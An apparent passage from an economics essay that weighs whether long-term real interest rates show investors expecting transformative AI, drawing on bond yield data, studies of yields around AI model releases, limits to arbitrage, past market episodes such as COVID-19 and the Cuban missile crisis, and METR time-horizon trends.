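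The horizon found for shares may not apply to bonds. Investors can easily overlook an extra percentage point of demand for bicycles, whereas economic growth of 30% a year would change the value of everything they own. But if investors neglected birth figures that were public and hardly disputed, they may well neglect a contested forecast about AI.

Like the Challenger case, the evidence on ageing and drought comes from comparisons, here between industries or countries, rather than from a change in the whole economy. Chow and colleagues found a correlation between real rates and growth over the next ten to twenty years, which suggests that bond investors can foresee growth more than five years ahead. But growth that starts fast often stays fast, so the correlation might be much the same if investors could foresee only the first few years.

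The Treasury market is also far larger than the markets in these studies. Recorded trading in the weather contracts came to a little over $10 billion across nearly two decades. A larger market attracts more researchers and makes it cheaper to trade on what they find, which is a reason to expect fewer pricing mistakes. But moving the 30-year real rate would take vastly more money than the modest sums with which a few far-sighted investors could correct the price of a bicycle maker's shares.

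## How bond markets have responded to AI since 2022

Between the end of 2022 and June 2026, the 30-year real interest rate in the US rose from 1.6% to 2.7%. The 2023 essay's model predicts a rise of about this size if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But many other things can raise interest rates, so economists have also studied bond yields around the dates when AI companies release new models. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fall around these dates. Bond investors may therefore be paying attention to AI, but yields seem to move in the opposite direction from what the Ramsey rule predicts for faster progress.

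### The rise in real yields

| Date | Yield on 30-year TIPS | Change since the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | – |
| 10 May 2023 | 1.6% | 0 |
| 21 November 2024 | 2.31% | +0.7 points |
| December 2025 (average) | 2.58% | +1.0 points |
| March 2026 (average) | 2.62% | +1.0 points |
| April 2026 (average) | 2.66% | +1.1 points |
| 11 June 2026 | 2.72% | +1.1 points |

The monthly averages come from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and the November 2024 figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's daily data. The June 2026 figure is from Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, which republishes Treasury data. The 2.75% that Halperin cited in March 2026 was a little above that month's average.

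These rates are high by recent standards. The St. Louis Fed's series for this maturity begins in February 2010, and Multpl lists the peak as 2.73%, in May 2026, compared with a long-run average of 1.14%. The rates are low only compared with what near-term transformative AI would imply. In the essay's model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 corresponds to a rate of roughly 8%.

Some writers have drawn much stronger conclusions from low rates than the model supports. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), the source of the May 2023 figure, noted that the one-year real rate was 1.2% and called this "utterly at odds" with the development of human-level AI within 20 years. But a one-year rate depends on growth over the next year, so it is almost no evidence about the 2040s.

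Real rates have risen 1.1 points since the end of 2022, which in the model corresponds to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. This is weak evidence that investors see such a chance, because the model converts any rise in rates into some probability of transformative AI, whatever its cause. The comparison also assumes that investors gave AI no weight at the end of 2022 and that nothing else has moved real rates since, although other causes moved them by two points in 2022 alone.

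The timing of the rise in real rates doesn't fit AI forecasts well either. Andrews and Farboodi report that the estimated probability of human-level AI before 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus climbed steeply after ChatGPT's release and was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023. But the 30-year real rate did not rise between the end of 2022 and May 2023, and most of its increase came over the following 18 months.

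Metaculus's forecast of a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2040 implies a chance of about 17% a year. If bond investors had shared that forecast and expected human-level AI to transform the economy immediately, the real rate should have risen by roughly 17 percentage points. But many people who expect human-level AI don't expect growth of 30% a year, so investors could agree with the forecast and still accept a real yield of 2.7%.

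AI may also have raised rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy. Companies borrow to build data centres, and this borrowing pushes up interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a bad investment. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) reports that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing is offsetting that effect for now. He adds that people whose wealth has grown are also pushing rates up by spending more.

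Government borrowing is another possible cause of the rise in yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that federal debt will grow from 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055. Investors may want a higher yield for holding that much debt. The level of the yield doesn't show how much of the rise is due to deficits, data centres, monetary policy or expectations of faster growth.

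### Yields around the release of AI models

Andrews and Farboodi try to isolate the effect of AI by examining many short periods instead of one long one. Unrelated news should be no more common around AI releases than at other times, so its effects should roughly cancel out over enough releases. They chose 30 dates on which one of four leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

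On average, Treasury yields fell around these model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and TIPS yields fell as well. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for at least six weeks after it. An early start is plausible because outsiders often see a model before the public does. For example, METR, which tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early.

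Andrews and Farboodi then estimated how likely chance alone was to produce such large falls. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. In another, they kept the real dates but shifted the history of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for one company's release prompting another's, but it requires many months of later data, so they left out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

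They also divided the releases by how forecasters reacted. Metaculus asks users when the first general AI system will be announced. Its criteria include passing a demanding Turing test and having general robotic abilities. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases ("faster" in the table) and later around 13 ("slower"). The table shows the probability of changes at least this large if AI releases had no effect on yields. These probabilities are adjusted because the study tested many maturities at once.

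| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields are concentrated around the faster releases. A further test ranked all 30 releases by how much the forecast and yields had each moved. Over 15 days either side, the releases that brought the forecast forward most tended to have the largest falls in yields (p = 0.003). Over 30 days, the relationship was much weaker (p = 0.441).

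The pattern around faster releases mostly persisted when Andrews and Farboodi tested other explanations. One of their dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but leaving out any single date makes little difference. Leaving out two or three can make the result statistically insignificant but doesn't change its direction. At long maturities, the falls in yields remain significant after adjusting for surprises in economic data, share price volatility and the tone of the news, or when the random comparison dates are drawn only from days with central bank meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

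Still, the evidence is weaker than its best figures suggest. Over the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer, the fall for all releases together could well be chance. Releases have also become so frequent that few days are far from one. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and their windows, counting 15 trading days either side, add up to almost 500 trading days in a year that has about 250.

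Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, moved unusually around the releases, except for short periods early in the window. This is also strange, because AI news important enough to move the whole Treasury market should have affected Nvidia's share price too. That price is so volatile, though, that a small response would be hard to see.

The standard theory can't easily explain why yields fell so much. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if lower growth expectations were the only cause, the average release reduced expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points (taking σ = 2), or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. Investors who had expected the economy to grow by 2% a year would then expect about 0.5%.

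If the cause was instead a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, the average release reduced the annual chance by 0.098 percentage points, and all the releases together reduced it by 2.93 points. Unless other news pushed it back up, investors must have put the chance at 2.9% a year or more at the end of 2022. That is close to Cotra's forecast, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the time. Without the chance of either outcome, the rate would have had to be below −1%.

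Real yields also ended 2025 about a percentage point higher than at the end of 2022. If 30 releases lowered long-term real rates by almost three points, something else must have raised them by almost four.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original version of this study were closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with many more open models, including those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. His sample had 23 open models and 24 closed ones.

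After releases of closed AI models, 30-year Treasury yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower, relative to their trend, than they had been 15 trading days before the release. After releases of open models, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. TIPS yields moved in the same directions, by about half as much. With the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero.

This removes the implausibly large total effect but makes the yield response harder to interpret. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. If investors were only revising their estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, yields should have moved in the same direction after both. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to invest in AI, which would increase borrowing and push rates up. Alternatively, investors may expect open models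 to do more for growth or to create greater dangers.

Whether a model was open or closed mattered more than how good it was, how close it was to the best model available or, among open models, whether a Chinese company had made it. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, a difference that Andrews and Farboodi emphasise. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they still found larger falls around releases that moved forecasts earlier, but the result was less statistically significant.

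The rise after open releases is hard to distinguish from chance in some of Björkegren's tests. There are only a few dozen releases and many ways to divide them, so at least one of these patterns could easily be due to chance.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

If yields do fall when AI improves, this may be because investors expect AI to slow consumption growth. Andrews and Farboodi can rule out that investors revised only their estimates of the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Either event would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move the prices of both by the same percentage. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also lowered their inflation expectations.

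Other economists have proposed ways faster growth could lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. The extra return that shares earn over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who depend on wages and hold safe bonds expect to spend less in future, so they are willing to lend at a lower rate. The growth rate in the Ramsey rule is then that of these people's consumption, which can be negative while the economy booms.

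*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had come to the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In its model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household receives a share of what the AI workers earn. The share is proportional to the household's capital that day, divided by the average and raised to the power λ (lambda). If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than the others gets a share about 10% larger. If λ is 4, its share is about 46% larger, because 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46.

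Households therefore compete to own capital before AI arrives. Only capital counts towards a household's share of AI earnings, so anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share and asks for a high interest rate in return. With λ = 1, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The competition is futile because households' shares don't grow when they all save more.

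The two models differ in who can benefit from AI. In the 2025 model every household can buy capital, while in the 2026 model many people own little of what AI makes valuable. Under the 2025 model, today's low rates would be strong evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI. If the 2026 model is closer to the truth, we can infer very little from low rates about what investors expect.

Saving by the rich could also lower rates, as Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. In his model AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The real rate eventually settles at

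R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the wealth of capital owners and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then doubles, it falls to 1.3%.

Andrews and Farboodi cite this model as a possible explanation for the falling yields, and Caballero does stress in the abstract of an earlier version that growing wealth lowers the return investors require. But in the July 2026 version, interest rates rise while companies invest heavily in AI. They fall later, and only if companies have installed enough capital before investors lose their excessive optimism. A 30-year yield covers both the boom and what follows, so the model doesn't clearly predict whether it should rise or fall today.

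Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer. Tax revenue depends heavily on growth, while much government spending does not. The CBO estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower over the next decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make federal debt worth $1.3 trillion more. They estimate that yields would fall by 0.7 percentage points as a result, though elsewhere in the post they put the fall at 1.01 points.

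This theory requires only small changes in expected growth. Across the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. On either of Lustig and colleagues' estimates, investors could have produced that fall by raising their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 percentage points per release, or around 0.2 points over all 17. That is far more plausible than a fall of 1.47 points, but it would also mean investors expect AI to be useful rather than transformative.

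The theory can't explain how bond markets would respond to much more extreme expectations, because healthy government finances don't make bonds attractive to people whose incomes are growing by 30% a year or who expect to die before the bonds mature. There is also some evidence against it. If investors thought that American government debt had become safer, the price of credit default swaps on it should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year swaps, even though five-year yields fell.

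Rates might also stay low if investors expect faster growth but are very unsure of it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use technology companies' spending on AI to infer what investors expect. They estimate long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk, but the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. Under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the rate by five percentage points. If Wachter and Wachter are right, a real yield of 2.7% is compatible with much faster growth than most economists expect, though still far less than 30% a year.

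None of these theories explains why yields fall around faster releases but don't rise around slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases weren't bad news, since the estimated probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose around them, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, published by the large bond investment firm PIMCO, cites Andrews and Farboodi as well as Lustig and colleagues, and concludes that AI may lower real rates over the medium term even if it speeds up growth later. This weakens the suspicion, raised in comments under the 2023 essay, that nobody in the bond market had considered how AI affects interest rates. But it also weakens the essay's argument, because an investor who shares PIMCO's view could expect AI to speed up growth and still buy long-term bonds.

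### DeepSeek and Nvidia

Studies that combine many releases over several weeks are poorly suited to measuring how long markets take to reprice. A single event in January 2025 gives a clearer, though very small, test. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January, when the American stock market was closed for a holiday. Nvidia's shares plunged a week later, on 27 January, and Björkegren notes that commentators blamed R1. The news report he cites put the loss at a record $589 billion and linked it to doubts about spending on AI.

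Investors had four full trading days to react to R1 before Nvidia's shares fell. The delay is longer if we count from DeepSeek's earlier releases, which Andrews and Farboodi list. DeepSeek released an early version of R1 on 20 November, 68 days before the fall, and V3, the model it built R1 on, on 26 December, 32 days before the fall. By coincidence, 32 days also separated the Wuhan lockdown from the first large fall in American shares in 2020.

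Critics can cite this episode as a recent case in which investors seem to have reacted late to public news about AI. Nvidia's shares are among the most closely watched in the world, and R1's possible effect on the company was not hard to see. But the reaction was late only if investors were right to think that R1 threatened Nvidia's sales. Otherwise, it made sense to ignore R1 for the first week.

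## Whether a correct forecast could be turned into profit

An investor who expected DeepSeek's R1 to hurt Nvidia could have bet against Nvidia's shares the day R1 was released and made a profit within a week. Defenders of the interest-rate argument rely on investors seeking such profits to correct real rates. But the incentive to bet is weaker if the bet takes years to pay off, if the investor may run out of money first, or if she will have no use for the profit.

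### How an investor can be right and still lose

In textbooks, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another, which takes no capital and carries no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that almost no real trade is like this. Its example is two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one trading at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, she collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, that exchange demands 5,000 marks from her immediately. If she can't pay, she has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices would eventually have converged.

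The danger is greater when the money belongs to clients who don't understand the trade and judge the trader by her recent results. When the gap between the prices widens, the trade becomes more attractive, but the clients see only a loss and may withdraw their money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, each dollar that clients have placed with a fund becomes

F = ax + 1 − a

where x is what the dollar is worth after the fund's gains or losses, and a measures how strongly clients react to them. If a is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money.

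Suppose a fund puts everything into an asset that will certainly be worth $1 in the end. It buys at 80 cents and the price then falls to 60 cents, so x is 0.75. If a is 1, the fund still has 75 cents of each dollar invested and will earn 67% on it when the price recovers. If a is 2, clients withdraw 25 of those 75 cents. If a is 4, they withdraw everything and lose a quarter of their money, even though the asset will still be worth $1 in the end. Fund managers who foresee this will bet less from the start, so the price stays wrong for longer.

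Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage. They are stronger for AI than in this model, where everyone learns the asset's true value on a known date, because nobody knows when bond investors will learn the truth about AI.

### Bets on the pandemic and on housing

The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman hardly had to wait. His firm considered selling all its investments because of the coronavirus, but in late February 2020 it bought credit default swaps instead, according to Pershing Square Holdings' *2019 Annual Report* (2020). In a letter to investors, Pershing Square (2020) reported paying $27 million in premiums and commissions. It sold the last of the swaps on 23 March, the day share prices reached their low, and received $2.6 billion in total.

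That is about 96 times the cost, in roughly a month. Much of the gain offset losses on shares the firm held, but it was still large for a firm that managed $7.3 billion a few weeks later, according to Financial Planning's *With coronavirus, Ackman considered liquidating portfolio*.

The swaps were cheap because investors in corporate debt were still calm. Ackman could also profit without any company defaulting. When other investors became frightened, the price of insurance against default rose, and he sold his swaps to them. If most of the $27 million was premiums for a single month, holding the same protection for a year until the panic arrived would have cost around $300 million.

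Michael Burry and John Paulson, the hedge fund managers who profited from the housing crash, had to pay premiums for years to insure against losses on mortgage bonds. Suppose a fund with $100 million insures $300 million of these bonds at 2% a year. It pays $6 million annually, so after three years it has lost 18% of its clients' money, even if its forecast is correct. If the bonds then lose half their value, it receives $150 million.

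Some of Burry's clients asked for their money back before his bet paid off, and he refused to return the part he had put into the swaps. Otherwise, he would have had to sell the swaps while they were cheap, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Paulson raised a separate fund for the trade, so its investors had at least chosen to bet against mortgages.

All three managers are well known because their bets paid off. We don't know how many investors bought insurance against earlier epidemics or housing crashes and got nothing. Burry and Paulson also had an advantage over someone betting on AI, because a credit default swap on mortgage bonds pays out when borrowers default, whatever other investors think.

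### Betting against long-term bonds

Chow and colleagues suggest shorting long-term government debt, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has publicly said he made such a bet. An ordinary investor could short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term TIPS.

The profit depends on the bonds' duration, which is roughly the percentage by which their price falls when their yield rises by one percentage point. LTPZ had a duration of 20 years. If investors came to accept Cotra's timeline and yields rose by three points, the fund would lose 3 × 20 = 60% of its value, and the short seller would gain that much.

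This approximation is poor for such a large change, because each further rise in the yield takes a percentage of a price that has already fallen. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a full estimate would need to correct for this.

They also estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in the whole market for Treasury bonds, most of which are not TIPS. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost them 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity account for 55% of that loss, so if only long-term rates rose, investors would lose a little over $1 trillion.

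But $1 trillion is the total that all the owners of these bonds would lose. A single short seller could earn only a small part of it, because her own selling would push the price down.

The bet has made money so far. The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.1 points between the end of 2022 and June 2026. Multiplying by 20 gives a profit of 22%, or about 19% with the more exact method. The short seller must also pay the bonds' yield to whoever lent them to her, though she earns interest on the cash from the sale. If that interest only matched inflation, holding the position cost her about 2% a year, and her profit was closer to 12%.

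The 12% gain doesn't show that people who expected transformative AI soon were right. In the 2023 essay's model, investors who saw a 50% chance of it by 2032 would have raised the yield by 6.5 percentage points, and the same bond would have lost about 70% of its value. Someone worried only about government deficits would have made the same bet and earned the same 12%.

She could also have lost a lot by starting earlier. The 30-year real yield has averaged about 1.1% since 2010, but it was −0.4% at the start of 2022. An investor who had shorted a 20-year bond at the average yield would have been down by more than a third by then, ignoring carrying costs. Her clients might well have left before yields rose by two percentage points later in 2022.

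Limits to arbitrage are a weaker explanation for why investors who already own long-term bonds would fail to correct a mispricing. A pension fund that expects real rates to rise can sell its 30-year TIPS and buy five-year ones without borrowing or risking margin calls. So if low rates are a mistake, the bonds' owners must be failing to see a reason to sell, in addition to a few well-informed hedge funds being unable to bet enough against them.

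### What the profit would be worth

Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing at today's rates and spending the money or giving it away. Many people who expect AI to advance quickly prefer a third option, buying shares in AI companies. The table compares all three.

| What happens | Betting against long-term TIPS | Borrowing at a fixed rate to spend now | Buying shares in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
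| AI boom, after investors see it coming | Large profit while money is still useful | Gain, because a much richer borrower repays the loan easily | Probably a large profit, though higher interest rates reduce it |
| Extinction, after investors see it coming | Profit, if she spends it in time | Gain, because she never repays the loan | Profit only if prices rise first and she sells and spends in time |
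| Slow progress | Carrying costs, and a larger loss if rates fall | Loss, because she repays out of an ordinary income | Probably a loss if the price assumed fast progress |
| The market never corrects before AI arrives | Carrying costs until then, followed by nothing (extinction) or a profit worth less to her (boom) | The same gain as in the first two rows | Nothing (extinction), or a profit if shareholders keep their rights (boom) |

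The value of a profit in a boom depends on how rich the investor has become by then. If σ is 1, as the essay assumes (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone who consumes c. A dollar is then worth a tenth as much to someone who spends $500,000 a year as to someone who spends $50,000.

At 30% growth, incomes take almost nine years to grow tenfold. A bet that pays out only then has to return more than $10 for each dollar staked, even if the boom is certain, and more than $20 if the boom has a 50% chance of happening. Ackman's swaps would have returned enough, but shorting a bond without extra borrowing would not, because a short seller can earn at most the bond's price.

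However, bond prices would fall as soon as investors noticed the boom, not nine years later. After one year of 30% growth, a dollar is still worth 77% as much as before (1/1.3). If AI speeds up growth over several years, investors should have time to enjoy the profit. The trade is much less attractive to people who expect extinction or expect AI to make everyone rich almost overnight.

### The objection that only spending can move rates

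A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum used this to argue that low rates are no evidence about AI timelines. Imagine a machine that will pay $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner on that day will be either dead or so rich that $100 means nothing to her, so she won't buy it the day before. Nobody will buy it two days before either, because they won't be able to resell it, and so on back to the present. The critic argued that nobody can get rich by betting on short timelines for the same reason, and that an investor who expects AI soon should spend more instead.

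If so, interest rates will rise only when enough people save less. The critic put the world's wealth at $500 trillion or more, and its annual saving at between a quarter and a third of world output, or at least $25 trillion. A billionaire who spent an extra $10 billion over five years would reduce that saving by less than 0.01%. The critic concluded that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save, so the interest rate reflects the views of well-off households more than those of the best-informed investors.

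Chow and colleagues had already answered part of this in the original essay. A short seller doesn't have to wait for AI to arrive, because she profits as soon as other investors change their minds. They argued that someone who refuses the bet has to believe both that AI will kill everyone very suddenly and that other investors won't see it coming. The critic replied that rates could rise in advance, but that there is no reason to expect this unless ordinary savers become convinced, so the short seller would be betting on public opinion.

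The critic is right about extinction but not about a boom. If economic growth reaches 30% a year, interest rates will be very high during the boom, whatever people believed before it. An investor who expects this has a reason to lend for a few months at a time and wait for better rates, rather than lend for 30 years at 2.7%. She saves as much as before but no longer buys long-term bonds, so their yield has to rise relative to short-term rates. Enough investors like her could raise the 30-year rate without anyone spending more. The machine would also keep some of its value in a boom, because its $100 would be worth as much to someone ten times richer as $10 is today.

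If everyone expects extinction, by contrast, lenders gain nothing by waiting for high rates later. The 30-year rate then rises only if people start spending their savings while they can, or if investors expect others to do so.

This makes the essay's second suggestion important, because borrowing to spend benefits the borrower even if the market never corrects. But the benefit may be small. In an example from the comments, a woman has $5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest, and learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. With logarithmic utility, she should spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 throughout. This change benefits her only as much as a 3% increase in her spending would.

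If most savers shared her forecast, they would all want to spend 82% more, and interest rates would have to rise steeply to stop them, which supports the rate argument. But the argument depends on savers trying to make such a large change even though each would gain almost nothing from it, and many might not bother.

Few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government. Cotra's timeline adds about three points to the 30-year rate in the essay's model, so someone who accepts it gains nothing by borrowing if her bank charges three points more than the Treasury pays. Someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years could pay up to 13 points more than the Treasury and still profit, so borrowing works best for people with the most extreme forecasts.

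A commenter who claimed no expertise argued that professional investors have little reason to estimate the risk of the world ending. Funds reward traders for picking shares that go up, the commenter wrote under an appendix to the essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, but nobody pays a trader to work out whether that risk is 1% or 10% so that clients can spend their savings in time.

Philanthropists are an exception to much of this. A donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has an urgent use for money before it happens, so she could gain much more than 3% by borrowing or winning a bet. But there are too few such donors to move the Treasury market.

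### The Cuban missile crisis

No market has ever faced a widely believed forecast of human extinction. The closest case is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that he would risk nuclear war to have the missiles removed. The next day, American shares fell by 2.63% and Treasury yields barely moved. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, points out that shares had fallen by 6.95% on a single day that May. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

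The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) suggests that because there was no war, investors judged the danger better than the media did. Econlib (2017) replies that a small fall in share prices should not reassure anyone, because even a 1% increase in the risk of nuclear war would have been one of the worst things ever to happen to the US. Econlib has the better argument, because peace was likely whether the chance of war was 1% or 20%. Also, if war would have made shares worthless, one extra percentage point of risk should have lowered their price by about 1%, a loss that is common on ordinary days.

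Finer tested whether investors were thinking about nuclear war by comparing the shares of 601 companies according to where the companies were headquartered. Government planners and the public expected Soviet missiles to hit the largest cities first. On the day after Kennedy's speech, shares of companies based in the ten most populous metropolitan areas did 0.73 percentage points worse than the others, after adjusting for industry and for how each share usually moves with the market. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of companies, and it closed as the crisis ended. A gap this large very rarely appeared when Finer assigned companies to cities at random 1,000 times.

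This is good evidence that investors priced in some risk of destruction. It counts against the historian Niall Ferguson's suggestion, which Finer discusses, that investors could not take in the danger or saw no point in acting on it. But the gap is weak evidence of whether they priced in enough risk. During tense periods, a large minority of Americans told pollsters they expected a world war within five years. From these polls and the frequency of crises, Finer estimates that people would have put the chance of a typical nuclear crisis ending in nuclear war at 9%.

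To reconcile that figure with a fall of only 2.63%, Finer has to assume that investors disliked risk less than economists usually suppose, even if war would only have halved survivors' consumption. Otherwise, either investors underreacted or the polls don't reflect what investors believed. Finer notes that a portfolio manager had little to gain from insuring clients against nuclear war. She would benefit only if she survived a war, and her lower returns could harm her career if no war came.

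The theory predicts that Treasury yields would barely move if investors believed what the polls suggest, even though that lack of movement seems to be the most damaging fact for the interest-rate argument. Most Americans gave themselves no better than even odds of surviving a nuclear war, and most also thought the country could recover from one. If investors expected half of them to die and the other half to consume half as much as before, a bond would be worth nothing to the dead, but under logarithmic utility each dollar it paid would be worth twice as much to the survivors. These two effects cancel exactly, so the interest rate stays the same whether the chance of war is 1% or 50%, provided the government still pays its debts.

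A danger that leaves nobody alive has no such offsetting effect. A 1% chance of extinction within four weeks should raise the interest on a four-week loan by about 1% of the amount lent, or 13 percentage points at a yearly rate. The yield on four-week Treasury debt fell by about half a basis point after Kennedy's speech, so bond investors were clearly not pricing in a 1% chance that everyone would be dead within the month. But hardly anyone was predicting that, so the crisis can't show whether investors would price in extinction if they expected it. It does suggest that they could fear an AI catastrophe with many survivors without real rates rising.

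*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) finds that the Cuban Missile Crisis seems to have had a limited effect on share prices on average. Among the worst 1% of returns, though, greater uncertainty in the US went with significantly larger losses in the American, Canadian and Mexican markets. The worst 1% of a year's trading amounts to two or three days, so this is weak evidence of how investors price catastrophe.

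Even so, they doubt that markets can properly price something as final as nuclear annihilation. They note that share prices in France and Poland fell less than 25% from their peaks when those countries were about to lose their independence early in the Second World War. The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* similarly argues that all-or-nothing outcomes are hard to price. Investors in 1962 also had less than a week between Kennedy's speech and Khrushchev's retreat, which is too little time to spend a lifetime's savings. People who expect AI to kill everyone within ten years have plenty of time to spend theirs, so if many savers came to agree, real rates would be more likely to reflect that view than they were in 1962.

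## How long a delay would have to last to explain the silence on AI

In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues argued that the useful question about market efficiency is how quickly prices reflect new information, and that for most things the answer is "pretty fast". Critics can agree that speed is the right question but argue that prices adjust more slowly. Investors were weeks late in early 2020 and years late before the housing crash. If they have been late on AI since ChatGPT came out, the delay has lasted nearly four years.

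| | COVID-19 | US housing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from public alarm to disaster | 48 days, from the Wuhan lockdown to the WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic | About four years, from the 2004 debate to Lehman's bankruptcy | Unknown, but nearly four years so far since ChatGPT |
| Public measure that settled the matter | Daily case counts outside China | Monthly figures for missed payments and house prices | None that both sides accept |
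| Delay before prices moved | Up to 32 days | One to three years | Nearly four years so far, if AI is near and the evidence has been good since 2022 |

By the critics' dates, investors in both crashes reacted roughly two-thirds of the way from the first public alarm to the disaster. In 2020 they reacted after 32 of the 48 days. In the housing crash they reacted after about 70% of the time, counting from the 2004 debate, or a little under 60%, counting from Bank A's warning in October 2005.

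Suppose investors react to AI at the same relative pace, counting from the release of ChatGPT. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, real rates should have jumped by spring 2026. If it arrives at the end of 2032, they shouldn't jump until 2029. Low rates today would then be evidence against the shortest timelines but almost none against a date in the 2030s. Two cases are a weak basis for a rule, and the COVID-19 delay nearly disappears if the alarm is dated from Italy's lockdown. Still, it makes sense that investors would take longer to react to a slower disaster, because the evidence builds up more slowly.

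### Measuring AI progress without agreeing on a date

AI's closest equivalent to a case count is METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

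Seven more doublings would turn 16 hours into about 2,000 hours, a full working year. That would take 20 months if each doubling takes 89 days, and about four years if each takes seven months, the average pace since 2019.

Halperin reached a much later date in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of the podcast hosted by the economists Benzell and Fradkin. He started from the seven-month pace but expected it to slow around 2030, when spending on computing would reach about $1 trillion a year and could no longer grow so fast. On that path, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in 2033 and year-long tasks in 2039. He then moved the date to the late 2040s to allow for work messier than METR's tests and for 99% reliability instead of 50%. Fradkin objected that the tests understate what AI can do, because they mostly run one model alone, whereas people at work combine several models and other software.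 But he also thought that METR's software tasks were unlike most work in the economy and revealed little about robotics.

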